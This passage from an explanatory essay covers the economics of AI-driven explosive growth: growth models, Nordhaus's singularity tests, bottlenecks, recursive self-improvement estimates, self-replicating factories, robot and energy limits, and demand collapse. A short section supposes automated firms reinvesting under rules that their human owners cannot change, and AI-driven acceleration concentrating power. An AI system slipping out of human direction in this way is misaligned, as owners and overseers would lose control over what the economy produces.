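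Limited natural resources would slow growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of land to the model, give it 5 per cent of income (more than natural resources receive now) and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and land. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at a constant rate, which equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and capital receives a third of income, as it does today, the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If capital received 95 per cent, the economy would grow by 20 per cent a year and double in less than four years. If the elasticity were below one, growth would eventually stop.

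### Machines that come up with ideas

Machines could also do research. A common model of how technology advances is:

growth of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they get in one another's way or duplicate work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Because β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. So far the world has compensated by training more of them.

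If machines did the research, R could grow with the economy instead of the population. Better technology would produce more output, which would pay for more machines, which would do more research. R would then rise roughly in step with A, so technology would grow at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each advance speeds up the next, and the model reaches infinite output on a definite date.

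The next table compares that outcome with steady growth and with growth that accelerates but never becomes infinite. All three paths start with output of 1 and growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Path | Growth rate | Output after 25 years | After 49 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (exponential) | Always 2 per cent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Accelerating (double exponential) | Rises by 2 per cent of itself each year | 1.9 | 5.3 | About 600 |
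| Finite-time (hyperbolic) | 2 per cent multiplied by output | 2 | 50 | None, because output became infinite in year 50 |

On the finite-time path, output first doubles in 25 years, then in 12½, then in 6¼. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, output would become infinite after 50 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must leave out something that would run short first. It might still be roughly right for most of those 50 years.

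Whether λ exceeds β varies between industries. The estimates that Trammell and Korinek collect put λ/β at about a third for the whole economy, about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. The high figures could be misleading, because chip designers also benefit from research in other industries. If the figure for the whole economy is right, automating research alone would not even sustain steady growth in a country with a constant population. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent.

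It could still produce a burst of progress on the way. By the same review's estimate, if AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has doubled about every ten months. The estimate assumes that a brain does 10¹⁵ computations a second, a tenth of the lowest figure in Restrepo's range. During such a burst, the virtual researchers might invent the machines that automate everything else.

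Automating production and research together has a much stronger effect than automating either one. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for finite-time growth when the elasticity is one in both activities:

ξ / (1 − α) > β

α is the weight of capital in production and ξ its weight in research. With a β of 3 and a ξ of 1, growth becomes explosive once α passes two thirds. It is about one third today. People could therefore still be doing a good deal of the work when growth took off, as long as their work was no harder to replace than this formula assumes.

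### Nordhaus's model and its six tests

Nordhaus tested whether anything like this had begun. He started from the premise that an economy "does not run on bits alone", because people need food, and factories need energy and materials. Ever cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy only if people can shift their spending towards it or firms can shift their production towards it.

He found no such switch in what people buy. In data on 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest made up a slightly shrinking share of the total. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

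Nordhaus modelled production with a fixed amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technical progress that makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year. He counted only information capital, such as computers and software, as capital, and every other input as labour. In his simulation, growth looks unremarkable for decades, then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although labour receives almost none of the total income. The simulation follows the accelerating path in the table above rather than the finite-time one.

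He then listed six signs that a real economy on this path would show and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. He counted a growth rate above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | It is close to one, and may be on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
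| Capital receives a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster compared with output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 and lately levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | The share has risen slowly | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
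| Industries outside computing show productivity gains that official statistics had missed | They show none on a broad scale | Negative |

Four of the six signs were absent or unclear, and the trends in the other two were so weak that they would take about a century to reach the levels his simulation requires. In the paper, published in an economics journal in 2021, he concluded that the singularity was "not near".

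Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. That version had a slightly different set of six tests, and he pointed out that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. He added that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were below one, so the model's most important assumption was probably wrong too. He still thought the paper set a good standard. He observed that many other models of a singularity were possible and asked whether anyone could produce a simple, concrete one that fitted the data better.

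A more basic weakness of the tests is that they look for a process that is already under way. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots that can do any job exist from the start but are initially too expensive to build. During that time, the economy grows steadily and workers receive a constant share of income. Wages rise as the economy accumulates ordinary equipment, until a robot is worth its price. If equipment has a weight of one third in production, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot. With $200,000 of capital per worker, companies start to build robots once the price is below $400,000. From then on, machines and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, and growth takes off. Most of Nordhaus's tests would have shown no sign of this change even a year before it happened.

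Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, disagreed about how much it proved. One accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and said that, based only on such economic arguments, he would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 per cent. But he agreed with a complaint that the method is no more trustworthy than fitting a curve to all of economic history, because it uses a fairly small amount of recent data and makes strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

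American agencies still publish figures on productivity, capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, and information capital, so researchers can rerun those four tests. The other two tests need new statistical studies.

The productivity test still seems negative, judging by overall growth. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from an American think tank, plots growth in the United States from 2002 to 2024 and finds no obvious increase. Kurzweil had suggested in 2001 that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, but it did so only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Most quarters in 2025 were also above that level. According to a simple forecasting model in the same post, a quarter of 5 per cent annualised growth would be within the normal range, and 10 per cent well outside it. Surveys of companies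 are consistent with the national figures. In one 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

The capital measures used in the tests are also far below the levels in Nordhaus's simulation. His trend implies that capital received about 40 per cent of income in 2015. If that trend has continued, the share is now about 45 per cent, but growth in his simulation becomes dramatic only when the share reaches 80 per cent. Spending on information-processing equipment was still below 2 per cent of American GDP in 2024. The figures for information capital could change quickly, however, because the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling every seven months.

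Kurzweil explains the missing growth by saying that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. A smartphone counts for the few hundred dollars it costs, although it does things that no amount of money could buy in 1965. He is right that people get more from such products than they pay for, but Nordhaus designed his sixth test to catch part of this missing value. If the computers that companies buy were much better than the statistics suggest, the industries that use them would show unexplained productivity gains, and they generally did not.

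### How much a few human tasks could hold back

The main argument against explosive growth rests on Hanson's point that the slowest-improving input holds back the rest. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set this out in a model that Trammell and Korinek summarise. In their model, production requires many tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest.

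If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines are unlimited, the most that the economy can produce is:

Y = L / (1 − b)²

where b is the share of tasks that machines can do. At 50 per cent automation, the limit is four times what people could produce alone. It is 100 times at 90 per cent and 10,000 times at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent there is no limit. Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none.

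In this model, automation can continue for centuries without growth accelerating. If engineers automate 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, much as it has in rich countries. Growth speeds up only if they automate a rising share of the remaining tasks each year, or automate them all. New tasks also keep appearing, so anyone who extrapolates from a list of today's jobs will probably expect full automation too early. But Chace argued that machines that could learn any job could do the new ones too, and Trammell and Korinek add that people have only a finite set of abilities for machines to match.

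By the same formula, an economy that went from 90 to 99 per cent automation in 20 years could grow by as much as 26 per cent a year over that period, if it had enough machines. People would still be essential at the end. A bottleneck therefore limits the size of a growth explosion, and its speed depends on how quickly machines take over the last few tasks.

Research also has bottlenecks. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million virtual scientists can't shorten a trial that takes five years. Competition might also discourage research. A company pays for an invention because it expects to profit until a rival produces a better one, and if rivals take a month instead of ten years, the invention may not be worth the money. In one model by Aghion and his colleagues, automating part of research slows growth for this reason. Researchers also learn from what happens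 in factories, shops and hospitals, and that information grows only as fast as the economy does.

Machines might, however, work together better than people do. Human researchers communicate slowly, whereas a laboratory could run one very large system instead of many separate minds. By one estimate, the average ability of human researchers has fallen as more people have joined the profession, a decline that copies of the best system would avoid. Trammell and Korinek also point out that many models of AI's effect on growth, including one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, cover production but not research. Such models can show modest gains from AI, but they omit the mechanism behind the most extreme predictions.

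### Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

The idea-producing loop would probably start in AI research, because the systems it produces can themselves do research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that loop would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

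The calculation has three steps. First, research makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a system of a given ability takes less computing. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled every year recently, so tripling research effort seems to triple efficiency. Second, more efficient algorithms produce more capable systems. Tripling efficiency raises a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about seven points. Third, more capable systems help with research. The loop sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by 15 per cent.

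Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, another seven points would less than double research effort instead of tripling it, so AI makes progress faster, but the progress would fade without more people and chips.

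The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and according to the paper their figure is very likely too high. In one earlier trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Writing code is also only part of research, so making engineers four times as fast does not make research four times as fast. But the estimate could also be too low, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

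Other evidence points to a growing contribution from AI, though much of it comes from the companies themselves:

- Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a long program can be worse than a short one.
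- When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by its staff and by its models, the model Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- Models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

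A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts that each use half the computing. If AI cut one part's computing to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the part that AI can't improve. The same arithmetic applies in the economy with an elasticity of 0.5. Computing for experiments could also run short. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, not on training the final versions of its models. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

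Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not speed up the rest of the economy. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They could become very good at designing better versions of themselves while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or repairing a roof. A company might then solve famous mathematics problems every week while GDP grew at its usual rate. According to the paper, this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

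### Fast growth and human direction

The formula for growth in an economy run by machines, growth = sA − d, also shows that the economy's speed is a poor guide to who directs it. A depends on engineering, but somebody or something has to choose s, the share of output that goes into new machines. If people choose it, they can slow even a very fast economy. When machines produce $2.20 of goods a year for every dollar of capital, and their owners invest a quarter of the goods, the economy grows by 50 per cent a year. If the owners invest just over 2 per cent and consume the rest, growth stops at once. They could also keep the growth but change what the machines make, such as hospitals instead of yachts.

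Nordhaus broadly assumes that people would own the corporations, either directly or through governments that tax them. He notes that income from capital would then still reach people, even if workers received almost none of the total. He says politics would determine how that income is shared. His argument establishes who would receive the income but not who would direct the corporations, since people can receive dividends from a company whose decisions they no longer control.

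Growth could also leave fewer people directing the economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power if one company or country reached self-sustaining acceleration first. That company or country might keep full control of its economy even if output doubled every year.

Slow growth wouldn't guarantee that humans still direct the economy, either. A group of automated firms might put half of everything they produce into replacing and adding machines, under rules that their shareholders can't change. If each dollar of capital produces only 12 cents of goods a year and 5 per cent of the machines wear out annually, the firms grow by 1 per cent a year. Nothing in the national accounts would look unusual, and a researcher rerunning Nordhaus's productivity test would find no sign of a singularity. Yet the shareholders would have no way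 to make the firms invest less or produce something else.

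## Could machines keep an economy going without human labour?

An automated battery factory would still need lithium, electricity, computer chips, lorries and roof repairs. If people supply any of these, they can stop the factory by withholding it. An economy without human labour would need machines to supply all of them, and more machines to build and repair those machines. It would also have to replace everything at least as fast as it wore out.

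### Two companies that need only each other

The Slate Star Codex essay gives a very simple example with two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money but will also trade it for the other's if the price is low enough. Alexander imagined the two companies settling into a stable loop and filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted.

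He gave no figures, but the loop's survival depends on them. Suppose that a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build, and that producing a tonne of steel wears out 0.3 of a robot. The steel in one robot then costs 0.6 of a robot, so the loop gets back more than it puts in. Start with 100 robots and 258 tonnes of steel. In one round, the steel company uses up the robots and produces 333 tonnes, while the robot company uses up the steel and builds 129 robots. Both stocks have grown by 29 per cent. In general:

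growth factor per round = 1 / √(a × b)

Here a is the amount of steel in a robot and b is the number of robots that a tonne of steel uses up. With these figures the factor is 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, and after ten rounds the companies have nearly 13 times as much of everything. If a tonne of steel used up 0.6 robots instead, the factor would be 0.91, so the loop would shrink by about 9 per cent a round and last only as long as somebody outside kept adding to it.

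The growing loop doesn't have to grow. To stay the same size, it needs to keep only 100 of its 129 new robots and 258 of its 333 tonnes. It could give away the rest, about 22 per cent of its output, every round for ever. A loop that needs no human labour could therefore still provide people with a large income, if they owned it or could tax it. (Whether anyone would finance a loop that had no customers is a separate problem.)

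The example treats ore, electricity and furnaces as free. Alexander admitted he didn't know enough to judge whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form such a loop, though he added that one such loop would be enough.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

John von Neumann worked out the general case before the middle of the last century. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes an economy as a list of processes, each with a fixed recipe of inputs and outputs. The only choice is how much to run each process. The problem is to find the largest number ρ for which, in every round and for every good:

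total output ≥ ρ × total input

*Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the economy can expand if the largest possible ρ is above 1 and contracts if it is below 1. For the steel and robot companies, ρ is 1.29. With more goods, the calculation requires a computer, but the principle is the same. Goods are useful in this model only as inputs to the next round. People could appear in it only as a process that turns food and housing into labour.

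The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that production recipes never improve and that doubling every input always doubles the output, so mines never run out and each new site is at least as good as the last. It also gives the best possible proportions of steelworks to power stations but does not specify who would arrange them.

Later economists proved "turnpike theorems" about such economies. If a plan is long enough, the quickest way to reach almost any final collection of goods is to grow as fast as possible for most of the plan and switch to the wanted goods near the end. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 30 years would therefore build steelworks for most of that time. In year 20, their economy would look just like Alexander's pointless one. An observer could tell them apart only by finding out whether the factories would start making shoes if someone ordered it.

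### The last 4 per cent

Closure is the share of the inputs a production system needs that the system can make for itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) test for it by asking whether a factory could have made every part of itself and its machines. The factory must also produce its own energy and have what they call information closure, meaning that it controls its own operations. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must be able to make the tools used to make the parts.

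The best-known attempt to design such a factory came from a 1980 summer study that NASA helped to sponsor, published as *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982). Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one of its designs, a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and grow outwards in a circle. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs for a floor, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it. Inside, one sector would extract chemicals from the soil, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines, including more machines for the factory itself.

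According to Freitas and Merkle, the study asked whether a factory could make all its own parts, in large enough numbers and fast enough. Engineers would fill a gap by adding another machine, but the factory would then have to make that machine's parts too, which could open new gaps. Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that the degree to which a factory could supply its own parts, known as closure, could reach 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the parts that must come from outside "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people need but their bodies can't make.

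Even with 96 per cent closure, the lunar factory's growth could be limited by supplies from Earth. Suppose the factory could otherwise double its mass every year, but 4 per cent of any new factory has to come from Earth and rockets can bring at most 40 tonnes of parts a year. The factory could then add no more than 1,000 tonnes a year, however large it became.

| Year | Factory with 100 per cent closure (tonnes) | Factory with 96 per cent closure (tonnes) |
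|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 7,600 |
| 20 | About 105 million | 17,600 |

For four years, the need for imported parts makes no difference to growth. After that, the incomplete factory adds the same 1,000 tonnes every year, however large it gets. If a tenth of it also wore out each year and repairs needed the same share of imported parts, it would stop growing at 10,000 tonnes. With 99 per cent closure, it would stop at 40,000 tonnes. Even 96 per cent closure is a bargain for the people paying for the rockets, because every tonne they send becomes 25 tonnes of factory. They also stay in control of the factory's growth because they can stop sending parts.

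Microchips topped every list of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the equipment that makes them weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it produces. A 100-ton seed can't devote that much of its mass to so few parts, but a whole country can, so closure becomes easier as a system gets bigger. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex, begun in 1918, came close to making every part of a car, using iron from Ford's own mines and rubber from his plantations in Brazil. The factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly make more factories, since that is how the existing ones were built.

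Some critics reply that those factories depend on people, which factories cannot make. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system counts as self-replicating if it makes all its own structure, whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but in an economy that humans no longer direct, machines would have to do the controlling too. NASA's lunar factory was to be reprogrammable by remote control, so people on Earth would have directed it even if every part came from the Moon.

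### How fast could automated industry double?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to American industry in a 2026 blog post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. He started with the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added figures for the equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. In the calculation, he replaced every worker with computing power, plus a $30,000 robot body for physical work, and worked out how fast the whole system could grow with no other change in technology.

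| | Factories run as they would in a national emergency | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest everything | Doubles in 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The figures allow for construction delays, poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. Robots and computers are a minor cost. Even if both were ten times as expensive, and factories ran no more than they do now, the economy would double in a little over two years if its owners reinvested everything. That estimate does not allow for delays or poorer ores. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, as it lacks the workers to run many more factories.

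Other estimates start from the price of a robot. A robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. By similar reasoning, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the robot population could double in a matter of months. But that calculation values a robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots became common. The steelworks and power stations needed to make and run the robots would also take no less time to build. Binder's slower figures are therefore a better guide to industry as a whole.

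Existing economies would also need time to shift towards making fewer consumer goods and more machinery. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models this shift, using energy production as the best single measure of an economy's size. With half of output reinvested and a construction delay of six months, energy production in the model doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

Binder writes that his results agree with earlier ones, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. All these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Vasco Grilo reposted an interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He thinks economists who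 forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

The calculation also assumes complete closure, because it ignores trade and treats an imported chip as something American industry could make by following the same recipe. In the comments under Binder's first post, one reader argued that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it could hold back the whole economy, perhaps not at the first doubling but by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can make up for them by building more plants at once. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that there could be a bottleneck within one of his larger categories. But an input can be a small share of the total and still be essential, as the lunar factory's vitamin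 parts were at only 4 per cent of its mass.

Binder has a better answer for tasks that machines can't learn. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone machines had replaced could do the remaining work. The argument holds if that work is easy to learn, such as packing boxes. But if it is maintaining the machines that print chips, most of the replaced workers would need years of training, and some would never manage it. In either case, the economy would still depend on human labour.

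### Robots in 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

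Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but it is the least informative figure. Most buyers want these robots for research or marketing, because they can't yet do much useful work. Robot arms, which mainly go to electronics and car factories, have long been used in industry, and their production is growing slowest.

Robots have become more dexterous. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* compared them to toddlers. By August 2026, according to Binder, they were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He argues that the hardware has been good enough for decades and that robots lack a competent controller. People operating machines by remote control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery.

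Those examples show that a machine can do skilled work with a person at the controls, but people used remote control only where a worker couldn't simply walk in, so the examples are weak evidence of whether robots can do ordinary jobs cheaply and reliably. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists cost, dexterity, running time and safety around people as unsolved problems. Running time may matter least of these. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, but if the $30,000 robot had to spend a quarter of its time charging, it would still pay for itself in eight weeks instead of six, while a robot that dropped one box in ten might never pay for itself.

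Factories have long come close to running without staff. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where about 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the company expected to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce within five years. Few factories have since run entirely without staff. In machining shops, people still typically remove finished parts and set up the next batch. Building humanoid robots also takes human workers. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, though it currently makes a few hundred.

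If robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, manufacturers could not meet the demand at once. Denain and Rivière assume that robots reach this level at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so this limit should rise. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers, managers and factory workers throughout, because capable robots could speed up production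 only after people had built many of them.

### Energy and minerals

In Binder's model, production of robots and other machinery can double within months, because a growing economy would need far more machinery than the United States now makes. Electricity generation takes years to double, because the country already produces a great deal of electricity and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their revenue.

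Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that about 1.5 trillion barrels remain, while building an economy five times the present size by today's methods would use 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. One of Binder's solar estimates includes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this would not make the supply reliable, and Binder agreed.

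Metals are less of a problem. The copper ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 per cent metal in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. In an economy ten times as large, the grade would fall to around 0.15 per cent, and each tonne of copper would need more than three times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Mining is also only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in mining costs would slow growth only a little. Scarcer elements could cause more trouble. Strong magnets need dysprosium to work at high temperatures, and most of it comes from southern China and Myanmar. Manufacturers could use ferrite magnets instead, but these store about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

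All these limits concern what machines could physically build. Binder's construction delays run from breaking ground to opening, so they leave out the wait for a permit or a grid connection. If robots could build a power station in six months but licensing took three years, the project's speed would depend mainly on licensing, and people decide how long that takes.

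## Could an economy run without human customers?

Many people think a fully automated economy would defeat itself because robots don't buy things. Robitzki's *New Futurist Fear* describes an essay by Kevin Morris, the editor of Electronic Engineering Journal, who imagines companies automating all their jobs and then making good, cheap products that the population can't afford.

This objection combines two claims. One is that spending would collapse while machines were replacing workers, because wages would fall faster than other buyers' spending rose. The other is that no economy can exist unless households buy what it makes. Either could be true without the other. For example, there might be a slump during the transition to an economy that later worked well without household customers.

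### Who does the spending

Statisticians divide spending on a country's output into four parts:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + (exports − imports)

Consumption is what households buy. Investment is mostly what firms spend on lasting things such as factories, machines and software, plus new housing. When a battery company buys lithium, statisticians don't count the purchase separately, because the price of the battery already includes it. If the company buys a robot to assemble the batteries, statisticians count that purchase as investment.

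Consumption does not have to be a large part of this sum. The table shows an invented economy with balanced trade that produces $100 of goods and pays $55 in wages, all of which the workers spend.

| What happens to the wages | Workers buy | Owners buy | Firms invest | Government buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers still earn them | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Owners receive them and leave them unspent | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
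| Owners spend them on themselves | 0 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Firms invest them | 0 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 100 |
| Government taxes them and pays them to former workers | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

If the money stays unspent, the slump would probably go deeper than 45, because firms that sell less also invest less. In the other cases, someone buys all the output. An economy that makes yachts and palaces for its owners still has human customers, though only a few. One reader of the Slate Star Codex essay argued that even if AI made nearly everyone obsolete, a few million very wealthy people would still buy things. Household purchases shrink to a small part of the total only when firms invest the money instead.

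The American economy is a long way from running without human customers. Households spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* puts that spending at more than two thirds of the economy.

Consumption's share of output has changed a great deal. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) puts it at 81.8 per cent in 1932, during the Depression. Households were buying less than before, but firms had almost stopped investing, so consumption made up more of what was left. By 1942 the share was down to about 53 per cent because the government was buying ships, tanks and aircraft, and factories were far busier than in 1932. An economy can therefore boom while consumption's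 share is low. Humans can also still direct such an economy, as people in government did when they decided what the wartime factories made.

### A slump on the way

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is the best-known recent account of how demand might collapse. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published it in February and labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their October 2026 peak. Companies have dismissed office workers and spent part of the savings on AI. The dismissed workers have cut their spending, and the companies that sold to them have protected their profits by replacing more staff. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down the pay of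 existing drivers.

Citrini concludes that this loop has "no natural brake", even though companies with falling sales have less to spend on machines. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen, so even a struggling company can afford to keep automating.

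The slump depends on how much of the staff's lost pay is spent by those who receive it instead. In the same example, the staff lose $30 million. The AI supplier gets half of that, and the company's owners keep the other half as long as sales hold up. Suppose the staff used to spend 95 per cent of their pay, while the supplier and the owners spend 60 per cent of what they gain, on themselves or on new equipment. Purchases then fall by $10.5 million. If the supplier and owners also spent 95 per cent, purchases would not fall.

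Citrini calls output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates "ghost GDP". Such output could not last long, because every sale is somebody's income. If people and firms don't spend that income, goods pile up unsold, companies cut production and GDP falls. In Citrini's own scenario, technology companies are spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and that money circulates through builders, chipmakers and power companies.

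In a rebuttal published by the trading firm Citadel Securities, its strategist Frank Flight argued that the scenario works only if labour income collapses completely and owners spend none of their profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Those conditions are stricter than necessary, since purchases fall in the example above even though the supplier and owners spend 60 per cent of their gains. Flight is more convincing about speed. Replacing office workers on such a scale would take far more computing than companies now use, and the extra demand would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This constraint would weaken as chip production grew, but in the meantime a central bank could cut interest rates and a government could send households money.

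Flight also pointed out that higher productivity raises real income. This is true for the country as a whole, but workers may wait a long time for their share. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Rising wages therefore can't have sustained that growth.

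Another part of the scenario works against its conclusion. In it, AI agents cancel households' forgotten subscriptions, find them cheaper insurance and compare dozens of delivery apps, which ruins companies that relied on customers' inertia. According to Fortune (2026), the plausibility of the whole thesis depends on how much of this "friction" AI can remove. But the fees that a delivery app loses go to drivers, restaurants or customers, who can spend the money on something else.

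By the autumn of 2026, the United States looked more like a country with too much demand than too little. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, led by investment and consumer spending, and economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. These figures and forecasts don't refute Citrini's scenario, which also has strong growth and rising profits until late 2026. Layoffs are a better test, because they begin early in 2026 in the scenario, whereas Reuters reported that actual layoffs were historically low. Less reassuringly, Reuters also reported that households were saving less and drawing on their savings to keep spending.

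### Firms that buy from firms

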